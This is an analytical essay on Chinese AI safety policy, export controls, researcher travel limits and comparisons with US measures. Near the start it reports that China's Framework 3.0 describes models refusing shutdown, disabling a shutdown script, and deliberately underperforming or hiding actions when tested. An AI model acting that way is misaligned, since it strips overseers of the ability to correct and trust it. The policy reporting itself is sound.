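Until about 2023, "AI safety" in Chinese policy mostly meant controlling content. Senior academics with links to the government then began to warn about catastrophic risks, including loss of human control. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Around the time of DeepSeek's R1 release, sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments similar to those made by companies from several countries in Seoul in May 2024. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and Sheehan find its claim to strong government support credible.

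These warnings have since reached the top leadership. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference that countries should ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", according to the translation in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American research institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, so it has a reason to look for such statements, but the speech was public.

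TC260's safety framework is the most detailed official account of the danger. *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) appeared in September 2024, and a second version followed a year later. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported the third version on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies produced it under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance.

Framework 3.0 warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own development as models learn to improve themselves, and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads. It describes models that refused to shut down and disabled the shutdown script, and others that deliberately performed worse or hid their actions when they detected a test. The framework calls for research on common principles for dealing with catastrophic risks, and for keeping AI under human control at all times. An appendix covers AI agents,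 which can use tools and act on a user's behalf.

The framework criticises open weights, even though Chinese companies publish many open models, because users can weaken or remove a model's safeguards and the developer can't repair every copy. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers argue open models help defenders, because cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify them. Both points are true. The framework also criticises closed models, because outsiders cannot easily check their safeguards, and it does not conclude that developers should keep their weights private.

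The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. Officials want to combine companies' own assessments with checks by third parties and the regulator. Wang Zhiwei, who works at the regulator's technical centre, told the state media outlet 央广网 that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). The tests for registering a chatbot are much more precise about politics than about these dangers.

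Guidance from TC260 can become compulsory in practice. The *Basic Security Requirements* were formally a technical document, but companies followed them because they needed to register. The regulator could make parts of Framework 3.0 compulsory in the same way, for example by asking whether a model resists shutdown. Those requirements would still apply only to services for the public, and China would need a new rule to cover a model that a company keeps to itself.

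### The law that keeps being promised

On 3 November 2026 the NDRC, the state planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its high-technology department, also promised safety standards and ethical rules covering AI from development to use. Wang said the agency would regularly review the rules and change those that no longer suited the technology (每经网, *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, 2026).

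Much of Wang's statement was about making compliance easier. New rules would come with transition periods, and agencies would recognise one another's regulatory findings. Companies could test products in "sandboxes", controlled trials with some protection if things go wrong. According to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), the five-year plan also mentions "trigger-based" supervision, a term that suggests officials would step in only under specified conditions.

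In the part of the statement most relevant to frontier models, Wang said the government would push developers and operators to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. With a duty to report, the state would learn early if a model had escaped its test environment. But Wang did not say which models the duty would cover, how soon a company would have to report or what would happen if it did not.

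There is good reason to doubt that a law is close. The NDRC had already promised in July to speed up the AI law, as IT之家 reported. China had earlier delayed plans for the law after ChatGPT appeared, preferring to adjust existing rules while its companies caught up. On 4 November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that the country still had no national law devoted to AI.

At the same press conference, Ren Zhongbao, another deputy director of Wang's department, promised "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in key technologies, using the new whole-of-nation system. By contrast, officials proposed standards, trial schemes and an ordinary law to address AI's dangers.

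### The Qiushi essay

The starkest warning came two weeks later in Qiushi. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. Some readers take the slightly ambiguous Chinese term to mean a looser "intelligence burst", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, although the reference to human survival is hard to read loosely.

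The warning is one sentence in a long essay on global governance. It is listed after deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. The recommendations are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants countries to share tools for detecting risks, set safety red lines, monitor AI and prepare emergency responses. Because rival governments distrust each other, the essay suggests starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It does not call for a slowdown or a limit on training.

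Qiushi belongs to the party's Central Committee, so its editors would be unlikely to print a claim about human survival that the leadership considered unacceptable. Matt Sheehan, quoted by jacquesthibs, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which makes an editorial oversight unlikely. But a Qiushi essay is not an order to ministries or companies. This one also gave no post or institution for its author, so it carried less weight than an article under Xi's name would have. Some readers may see it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

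The essay describes an existential threat, the first step in securitization, but does not use it to justify measures outside normal politics. Qing Yuan objects to countries stretching the concept of national security to cover AI, and blames "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States, for cutting up the global supply chain with export controls. The Chinese leaders who decided in January 1955 to build the bomb saw a foreign threat and wanted a weapon. Qing Yuan sees a threat from the technology itself and wants countries to restrain it together, which gives no reason to hurry towards a more powerful model.

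Fear of losing control of AI could still lead the Chinese government to inspect laboratories, require approval for large training runs or put the most capable models under guard. By early December 2026 it had announced no binding requirements of this kind for frontier models, leaving much up to developers. Zhou Li credits Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with 84.5 points on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, but no published rule required Z.ai to have an outside body test those abilities before it released the weights. Officials may have asked for such a test informally.

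Chinese developers are also openly pursuing the self-improvement that official documents warn about. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Under the Interim Measures, neither company would have to register this research until it offered the result to the public.

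## Controls on AI exports, foreign takeovers and researchers' travel

In 2026 the Chinese government began to restrict AI researchers' travel, foreign takeovers of AI companies and exports of AI technology. The chatbot rules had left developers free to train models and publish weights. The new measures restrict leading researchers much more than they restrict published models.

Some of these steps are published rules, but others are known only from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

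| 2026 | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | The NDRC orders the parties to undo Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus | Published decision |
| May | Leading AI staff at private firms need approval to travel abroad | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| June | The government tightens control of overseas deals | Published rules, in force from 1 July |
| June to July | The Commerce Ministry discusses limits on foreign access to top models | Reuters' unnamed sources |
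| 31 July | The State Council issues new exit and entry rules | Published rules, in force from 15 September |
| 28 September | Some spouses and children also need approval to travel | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| 16 October | The government proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies | Published draft, with compulsory registration from the same day |

### Permission to travel

In May Bloomberg reported that senior AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. Some DeepSeek executives had reportedly faced travel restrictions in 2025, so the main change was that the practice had spread to other firms.

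Bloomberg reported on 28 September that government agencies had told some leading AI and chip specialists that their spouses and children also needed approval to travel abroad, according to a summary by the South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026). Those affected included founders of major start-ups and heads of AI companies that officials considered strategically important. Officials planned to add more people over time, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026).

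An executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company also told Sing Tao that the company's staff with access to secrets had been under travel restrictions for several years, and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. Their families could still travel, and their children could apply to study abroad as usual. This suggests that the family rule applies only to a small group, and that chip companies faced such controls before most AI developers did.

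A rule that keeps a researcher's spouse and children in China during a trip abroad makes emigration harder, because it gives the researcher a strong reason to return.

These travel approvals are the AI measure that China has taken most directly from its handling of strategic weapons. It already restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and employees of state companies, and has now extended the practice to private firms. But AI researchers can still choose their employers and change jobs, unlike the scientists who designed China's nuclear bomb.

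The policy could also discourage people from coming back to China. Chinese AI institutes still recruit abroad, as the weapons programmes did. A Chinese researcher at an American laboratory now has to consider that taking a job in Hangzhou might make it difficult for them, and perhaps their whole family, to leave the country again.

### The new exit bans

The State Council's published exit rules, *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), let officials impose exit bans of six months to three years on citizens who have been detained for document fraud or illegal border crossing, or who have committed offences abroad that harm national security and interests. The important provision for AI lets the Commerce Ministry and other departments stop citizens from leaving, with no set time limit, if they break the rules on export controls or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

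Officials must normally tell the person in writing why they have imposed a ban and how to challenge it. They can skip this if the notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could easily use this exception against a leading AI researcher.

These bans punish or prevent violations, while the approvals that Bloomberg describes apply to people who have broken no rule. The two are still connected, because the more AI technologies the Commerce Ministry controls, the more easily an engineer who works with foreigners can commit a violation.

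Nobody outside the government yet knows how often officials will use the new power. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore expects that only actual cases will make this clear, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Global Times called the rules a refinement of existing ones and accused foreign media of raising a false alarm.

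Exit bans were already common. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail article, cites the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, which counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing such bans in 2025, after a tenfold rise in five years. AI staff can account for very few of these. Because China uses exit bans so widely, the new rules are weaker evidence of special treatment for AI than the approvals are, even though reports of the approvals rely on unnamed sources.

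### The sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that became famous in spring 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, according to South Reviews' *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). In April 2026 the NDRC's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that the deal was over and it was independent again.

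The legal basis was therefore China's power to review foreign investment for threats to national security. Governments usually use such reviews to stop foreigners from buying domestic companies, but here the buyer was American and the company had moved to Singapore. South Reviews treats the Singapore company as a shell for technology developed in China. It reports that a research institute at Fudan University criticised such moves as "bathing-style", meaning that a company washes off its Chinese origins before a sale. On this reasoning, where engineers developed the technology matters more than where the company is based.

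The government also investigated whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An investment review is simpler for officials because they can judge a sale dangerous without proving that anyone exported something illegally.

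A start-up trying the same route now would face more obstacles. The rules issued in June cover overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data and affect national security. Since 16 October, companies have also had to register if a foreign party plans to take over the owner of a listed technology in China. The founders could face an exit ban if they broke these export rules.

Beijing may also limit foreign investment in companies that stay in China. One of Reuters' sources said officials had raised the idea of restricting who can fund Chinese AI start-ups. American investors would be an obvious target after the Manus sale, though the report does not single them out. If officials excluded American investors, start-ups would rely more on Chinese technology companies and state funds, and the state would gain influence over the start-ups without buying control.

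China needs rules to block foreign takeovers of AI companies because it has left those companies in private hands. The bomb programme needed no such rules because its institutes belonged to a government ministry, the Second Ministry, and could not be bought.

### The talks in June and July

Over about a month in June and early July, the Commerce Ministry held meetings with leading technology companies about limiting foreign access to China's best models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, as did officials from the NDRC. Three people described the talks to Reuters. Two said the proposals covered both closed models and more open ones, and the limits might apply only to future models.

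Two sources also said Chinese officials were deeply concerned that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit weaknesses in software and that Washington might use it against China. This fear is a better reason to strengthen China's computer defences than to keep Chinese models at home. But it could also have persuaded officials that a Chinese model with similar hacking abilities would be too valuable, or too dangerous, to give away.

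According to one source, officials discussed making the leak or theft of a company's AI technology an offence under the national security law. The law would then treat a private company's unpublished weights and training methods more like the design of a nuclear bomb, as secrets whose loss harms the country as well as the company. The measures published in October do not include such an offence.

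Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). The talks very likely took place, given the draft that followed in October. The proposals on theft and funding are less certain, because each comes from a single person.

The companies seem to have influenced the draft. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that officials began preparing it in the first half of the year. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who joined the discussions said the technical criteria kept changing to follow the industry and the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. A state outlet has reason to present the process as considerate, but officials had discussed limits on open models in July, and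 the October draft mostly leaves those models unrestricted.

### What the October draft covers

China has kept a technology export catalogue since 2001. Companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited, and need a licence for those listed as restricted. They can export other technologies freely but must register the contract, according to a Commerce Ministry statement of July 2025.

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce and Science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The proposal would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The table lists the main AI items, mostly as South Reviews and Yuyuan Tantian describe them.

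| Technology | Proposed ban | Proposed licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", and the key technology of models that used at least 10^26 calculations in training, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten |
| AI agents | High-performing agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that pass set tests, such as splitting a task into at least 20 steps or choosing accurately among 200 tools |
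| Chips and computing clusters | None | Design of AI chips, and fast connections between the chips in a large cluster |
| Hacking | AI that generates and alters malicious code | AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities |

Chinese data law distinguishes "core data", which has the greatest bearing on national security and the economy, from "important data", a broader and less sensitive category. A small model could therefore fall under the ban because of its training data, while a much larger one would only need a licence.

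The size and ranking tests would cover most Chinese models near the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Rankings change with every major release, so a model could need a licence one month and not the next.

The draft defines exports fairly narrowly. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said on 16 October that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API (which lets the customer's software send requests to the developer's servers) does not receive the technology. The same applies to online software subscriptions and to small versions of a model that run on a user's own device. A company that installs a restricted model abroad is exporting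 it and would need a licence.

The draft also does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Developers that release new models openly would receive an automatic licence, as 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports. The ministry says this simplified procedure would let companies export practically as soon as they report. The procedure would also cover Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, chips they have manufactured abroad, joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards.

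China promises even easier treatment for some technology shared with members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July with 29 founding countries. This gives other governments a reason to join and makes the catalogue useful for diplomacy as well as security.

### Registration before the rules are final

The licence requirements are still a draft, but since 16 October companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. 商务部 (2026), the ministry's announcement, gives three main cases: selling the technology to a foreign party, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign party take over its owner. The ministry can add others. A company has to decide for itself whether its technology is on the list, then state the recipient, country, intended use and expected price.

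According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered within about a week and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration was not a first permission to operate abroad. The speed suggests that registration was a formality for these two companies. But state media had reason to publicise easy cases while foreign customers were worried, and nobody has published a list of applications that went badly.

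The public could comment until 15 November. The government had apparently not issued a final catalogue by early December, but that is not evidence that it has changed its mind. The previous revision took from 2 January to 15 July 2025, even though it only added one technology, modified one and removed three. At the same pace, the AI rules would become final in late April 2027.

On 1 December the Commerce Ministry announced final controls on some robots, separate from the draft catalogue. From 29 December exporters will need licences for certain legged robots and their components, software and technology, according to TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

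### One model, three ways abroad

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a 2.5-trillion-parameter model without using core or important data, and has not published the weights. A carmaker in Germany wants to use the model. The Hangzhou company can sell access through an API, publish the weights, or install the model on the carmaker's own server.

| How the carmaker gets the model | Who ends up with the weights | Under the draft rules |
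|---|---|---|
| API, from servers in China | Only the developer | Not a technology export, so no licence |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Installation on the carmaker's server | The developer and the carmaker | An export that needs an ordinary licence |

To serve the API from its own cloud in Frankfurt, the developer would first have to move the weights there, which would also count as an export. The ministry considers the risk fairly controllable because the developer keeps the weights, so it would issue an automatic licence.

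The private installation needs the ordinary licence, even though only one customer receives the weights. If the developer published the weights instead, it would not need that licence, and the carmaker could download the model without asking anyone. This difference in treatment makes little sense if officials want to keep technology from foreigners, but more if they want to track private deals while encouraging open release, which brings Chinese models users and influence abroad.

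The draft would, however, prohibit the export of a model trained on core data. An automatic licence presumably can't override a ban, so the developer could neither install the model in Germany nor publish the weights. The ministry mentioned only restricted models in its assurance about APIs, so it is unclear whether the assurance applies to prohibited ones.

### Proposed tiers for open weights

Some Chinese legal scholars want much tighter rules on publishing weights. At a discussion of open-source AI held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers could release basic, general-purpose models after a simple filing. They would need a security assessment before releasing frontier models, which would also come under export controls. Models that bear directly on national security would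 in principle stay closed or be open only to a limited group, which in practice would mostly mean use within China.

Huang Li, whose research Cheung and Wang also describe, goes further and proposes a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find weaknesses in computer systems. Many general-purpose models can find such weaknesses to some degree, so the list's effect would depend on where officials set the threshold.

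A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that weights can be left open because few people have enough computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and the country that does, the United States, already has stronger ones. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a rival state will gain an advantage, but it is less convincing about criminals, who may need to run only a few copies of a model to break into a company's network.

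The tiers are still scholars' proposals. Yuyuan Tantian was explaining the idea to a general audience by late July, so it had some official favour. The government's October draft has a similar structure, with free, restricted and prohibited technologies. But Chen would have a frontier model examined before its developer published it, whereas the draft would license the release automatically. For most frontier models, the draft is much closer to Chen's lowest tier than to his middle one.

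### Is China closing its AI?

The October announcement alarmed foreign companies that build on Chinese models, and people in China and abroad began calling it an "AI ban". South Reviews headlined its article "No escape" and described a new phase in which technological sovereignty comes first. On this view, China gave its models away while it was catching up and will keep them for itself now that they are valuable. The travel approvals, the Manus order and the July talks support this view.

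Columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now. The draft fits this reading better, since it leaves API access and published models outside the controls and gives new open releases an automatic licence. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in the world, nineteen days after the announcement. The government could have blocked that release if it had wanted to stop Chinese models from spreading.

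Even if Thorbecke is right, foreign users still face a real risk. Once the catalogue is final, officials could end automatic licences for open releases by changing one provision. They would also have a register of which companies send what technology to whom. Copies already downloaded would keep working, but developers abroad could lose access to later versions.

China has used its controls on AI companies and people. It has undone a $2 billion sale and, if Bloomberg's sources are right, decides which leading researchers may take their families abroad. It has been more lenient with model weights, for a practical reason. Published weights let foreigners use today's model, but they do not reveal everything about how the developer trained it. Researchers who leave take that knowledge with them and could use it to build the next model.

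The weapons programmes guarded both their scientists and what they built. China would be treating AI more like those programmes if it refused to let a company publish a model's weights, and the most likely reason for refusing is the model's hacking ability. The draft would ban the export of AI that generates malicious code, and Z.ai's newest open-weight model can reportedly build complete hacking tools. That model is exempt because it is already public. Officials will have to decide whether its successor counts as a general-purpose model, which Z.ai could publish with an automatic licence, or as a prohibited technology.

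## How far Chinese and American security measures mirror each other

China and the United States have both tightened their control of AI since 2022, and each government often cites the other as a reason, but they have seldom copied each other. Their measures match most closely on exports of frontier models, where China's October 2026 draft uses the same computing-power threshold as a January 2025 American rule. In most other areas, the two governments restrict different things or restrict the same thing from opposite sides.

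### A test for mirroring

One country's security measure mirrors the other's if the two meet three conditions. They must be the same kind of measure, such as an export licence or a ban on government purchases. They must target the same flow of goods, money or knowledge, or each country's own equivalent of it. They must also be linked, either by a reason officials give or by a sequence of events that would otherwise be hard to explain.

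Governments can arrive at similar measures in different ways. One may imitate the other because a measure seems to work, or it may retaliate, often in a different form. In December 2024, for example, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, to the United States the day after a new round of American chip controls.

Both governments may instead be responding independently to the same event. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos found decades-old software bugs and thousands of other serious flaws. Officials in Washington and Beijing had reason to worry about such a model whatever the other government did.

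### What the United States has restricted

Washington's main measure has been to deny China the most advanced AI chips, which it first restricted in October 2022. It has tightened the rules several times since. The Council on Foreign Relations calls advanced chips, and especially their design, the only major AI input in which the United States still has a monopoly. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

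Chinese companies could get around the ban by renting chips in other countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department issued a rule against this in mid-November, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need extra licences, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

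The new rule could slow Moonshot's model releases. The company usually publishes a major model every six months, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The United States has also moved to restrict its own models. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

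Thirteen months later, in June 2026, the same administration went further and ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, away from its Fable and Mythos models. The government worried that foreign military intelligence services might misuse American models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, The Straits Times reported. By early July the government had lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos. No known Chinese order has cut off a leading model's users so suddenly.

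American officials also make informal requests. The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. The request resembles Chinese officials' "window guidance". The companies seem to have followed it only in part, as DeepSeek did when asked to train on Huawei's chips.

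Other American measures target Chinese companies. Z.ai has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, so US export rules require American firms to get a licence before supplying it with goods or technology. The government nearly added DeepSeek too, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). Treasury rules in force since January 2025 ban some American investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and require investors to report others.

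In a joint report of November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China compared the Chinese models that American companies use with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that models will be harder to remove, since a company can download one, rename it and build it into another product. According to the news site The Record, they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open-weight models. These are recommendations, and American companies may still use Chinese models such as Qwen or Kimi.

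### The dispute over copied models

American complaints that Chinese developers copy American models have become much more official during 2026. In April the House Select Committee on China accused China of extracting American models' abilities through "industrial-scale fraud" in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

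The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. They said the companies hid behind resellers and proxies known as "transfer stations", and that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions. They also said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it.

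China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day. Its spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of double standards (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The two governments agree on more than their tone suggests. The American agencies also accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, but they object to companies evading access rules and using a competitor's restricted model to build their own.

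According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Washington had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. Anthropic had meanwhile made copying harder. One change stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a trick that can help them extract a model's reasoning.

The Chinese proposal to make AI theft a national security offence came after the House committee's April report, and officials in both countries presented harm to a private developer as harm to the nation. But the Americans complained about outsiders who query a model over the internet, while the Chinese proposal seems to have been aimed at people who steal or leak unpublished technology. No Chinese official is known to have cited the American complaints as a reason for it.

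### Eight areas compared

The table applies the test to eight areas. "Not shown" means that the measures could be connected but no public evidence connects them.

| Area | United States | China | Same kind? | Same target? | Linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Bans sales of the best AI chips to China | Pays for Chinese chips and chipmaking machines | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model transfer | Rule of January 2025 on closed weights, withdrawn in May 2025 | Draft licences for frontier models, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably |
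| Investment | Bans some American investment in Chinese AI | Blocked Meta's purchase of Manus | Partly | Yes | Not shown |
| People | Barred foreigners from two models | Makes leading researchers ask permission to travel | No | No | No |
| Theft of model capabilities | Official accusations and proposed penalties | Discussed a national security offence | Yes | Partly | Not shown |
| Government procurement | Proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts | Bars foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres | Yes | No | Not shown |
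| Secrecy | Restricted Mythos and asked for a pause in cryptography research | Lets companies publish the weights of leading models | No | Yes | No |
| Ownership | Leaves the leading developers to private investors | State investors hold minority stakes, such as about 5 percent of DeepSeek | No | Yes | No |

Only model transfer meets all three conditions. The link is clearest for chips, but there China responded to an export ban by building substitutes. Both governments restrict American investment in Chinese AI, but for different reasons. Washington limits what Americans can buy because it does not want to fund a rival's progress, while Beijing limits what Chinese founders can sell because it does not want to lose promising companies.

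Contrary to the usual picture of the two countries, the American government did more in 2026 than the Chinese government, at least in public, to keep a leading model and its discoveries away from outsiders.

Some similarities could arise even if neither government paid any attention to the other. Wu (2025) finds that AI regulation is becoming fragmented in both countries. American states lead while the federal government plays a limited role, and Chinese local governments try out policies under a stronger central government. Wu attributes the fragmentation to technology companies, which increasingly regulate AI alongside officials in both countries.

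### Why the model export rules pass

The American rule of January 2025 and the Chinese draft of October 2026 both require a company to get a licence before sending certain AI technology abroad. Each covers the country's own most powerful models, and applies to the technology itself rather than to foreigners' use of it online.

The Chinese draft and the American measure both set a threshold of 10^26 calculations in training and exempted models whose weights were already public, though the Chinese draft also included tests of size and ranking.

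Whether China was following the American example is the least certain part of the comparison. The Commerce Ministry did not say it was. It said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Mythos had already drawn attention to that danger, and the ministry was discussing limits on Chinese models within weeks of the American order of June 2026. Alarm at Mythos could therefore explain why both governments acted that summer without either copying the other.

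It does not explain why they chose the same number. The American threshold is older than Mythos, since President Biden's executive order on AI used it in 2023. Chinese officials may have taken it from the withdrawn export rule or from American practice in general. They could also have chosen a round number independently, but this is less likely because people in Beijing follow American export controls closely.

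The Chinese draft looks like imitation rather than retaliation. A retaliatory measure would punish American customers for what Washington had done, but the draft lets them keep using Chinese models online and download new open ones. The Chinese government copied a measure that its American inventors had abandoned, and adapted it to an industry that publishes its best models.

### Why the travel permits fail

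The United States has no counterpart to China's travel approvals for AI researchers. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic does not normally need the government's permission to go abroad. American officials and contractors with security clearances must report foreign travel because they have access to government secrets. Some Chinese researchers, however, reportedly need approval because of what they know about a private company's technology.

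The Chinese approvals stop Chinese citizens from leaving, whereas the nearest American measures restrict the use of models and work on chips. The June 2026 order stopped foreigners from using two models. The chip controls of October 2022 also barred Americans without a licence from helping China make advanced chips. Like the Chinese approvals, that rule is meant to keep expertise from a rival, but it leaves people free to travel.

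Fear of the United States probably contributed to the Chinese policy. According to a Reuters headline cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), China told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States over security concerns. But the later requirement for approval applies to travel anywhere and extends controls that China already placed on nuclear scientists, so China did not need an American example.

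### Denying inputs and building substitutes

The two governments began with opposite measures because they had different things to protect. In 2022 American companies designed the chips that Chinese developers needed, so Washington could hope to slow China by withholding them. Beijing had nothing equivalent in AI to withhold. It could put pressure on the United States by withholding minerals such as gallium, as it did in 2024, but that would not give Chinese developers the chips they needed to train models. It therefore paid for factories, machines and chips of its own.

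Bartley argues in *China's AI Development Trajectory* (2025) that the American bans led Chinese planners to take firmer control of chips and computing power once they saw that companies and local subsidies could not fill the gap. China had aimed to make 70 percent of the semiconductors it used by 2025, but made an estimated 30 percent in 2024. But the self-sufficiency drive began with government guidelines in 2014, so the 2022 controls accelerated an existing policy.

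Chinese commentators agree that more curbs will only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Moonshot's expected delays show that this is partly bravado. But Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, which were "probably many years behind". As a result, Washington may block a Chinese developer from buying the best chip while Beijing prefers that the developer not buy the second best.

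American policy on chip exports may come to depend directly on China's progress in chipmaking. One bill that the House Select Committee on China supports would bar American firms from selling China advanced chips that it cannot make at scale. Each Chinese success in making substitutes would then let American firms sell more.

Chinese and American security measures have become more alike as the two countries' AI industries have. Beijing began trying to keep its AI in the country only once that AI was valuable. Before DeepSeek's success, few foreign companies wanted to buy a Chinese AI start-up or depended on Chinese models. By 2026 Meta was willing to pay $2 billion for Manus, and American firms were running Qwen. Over the same period, Washington began to worry about American models leaking abroad and Chinese models entering the United States.

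### Research on AI as a security issue

Most academic work on these measures uses the idea of securitization. For China, the starting point is *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021), which argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness and the party's hold on power made such language persuasive, and rivalry with other great powers made it more so.

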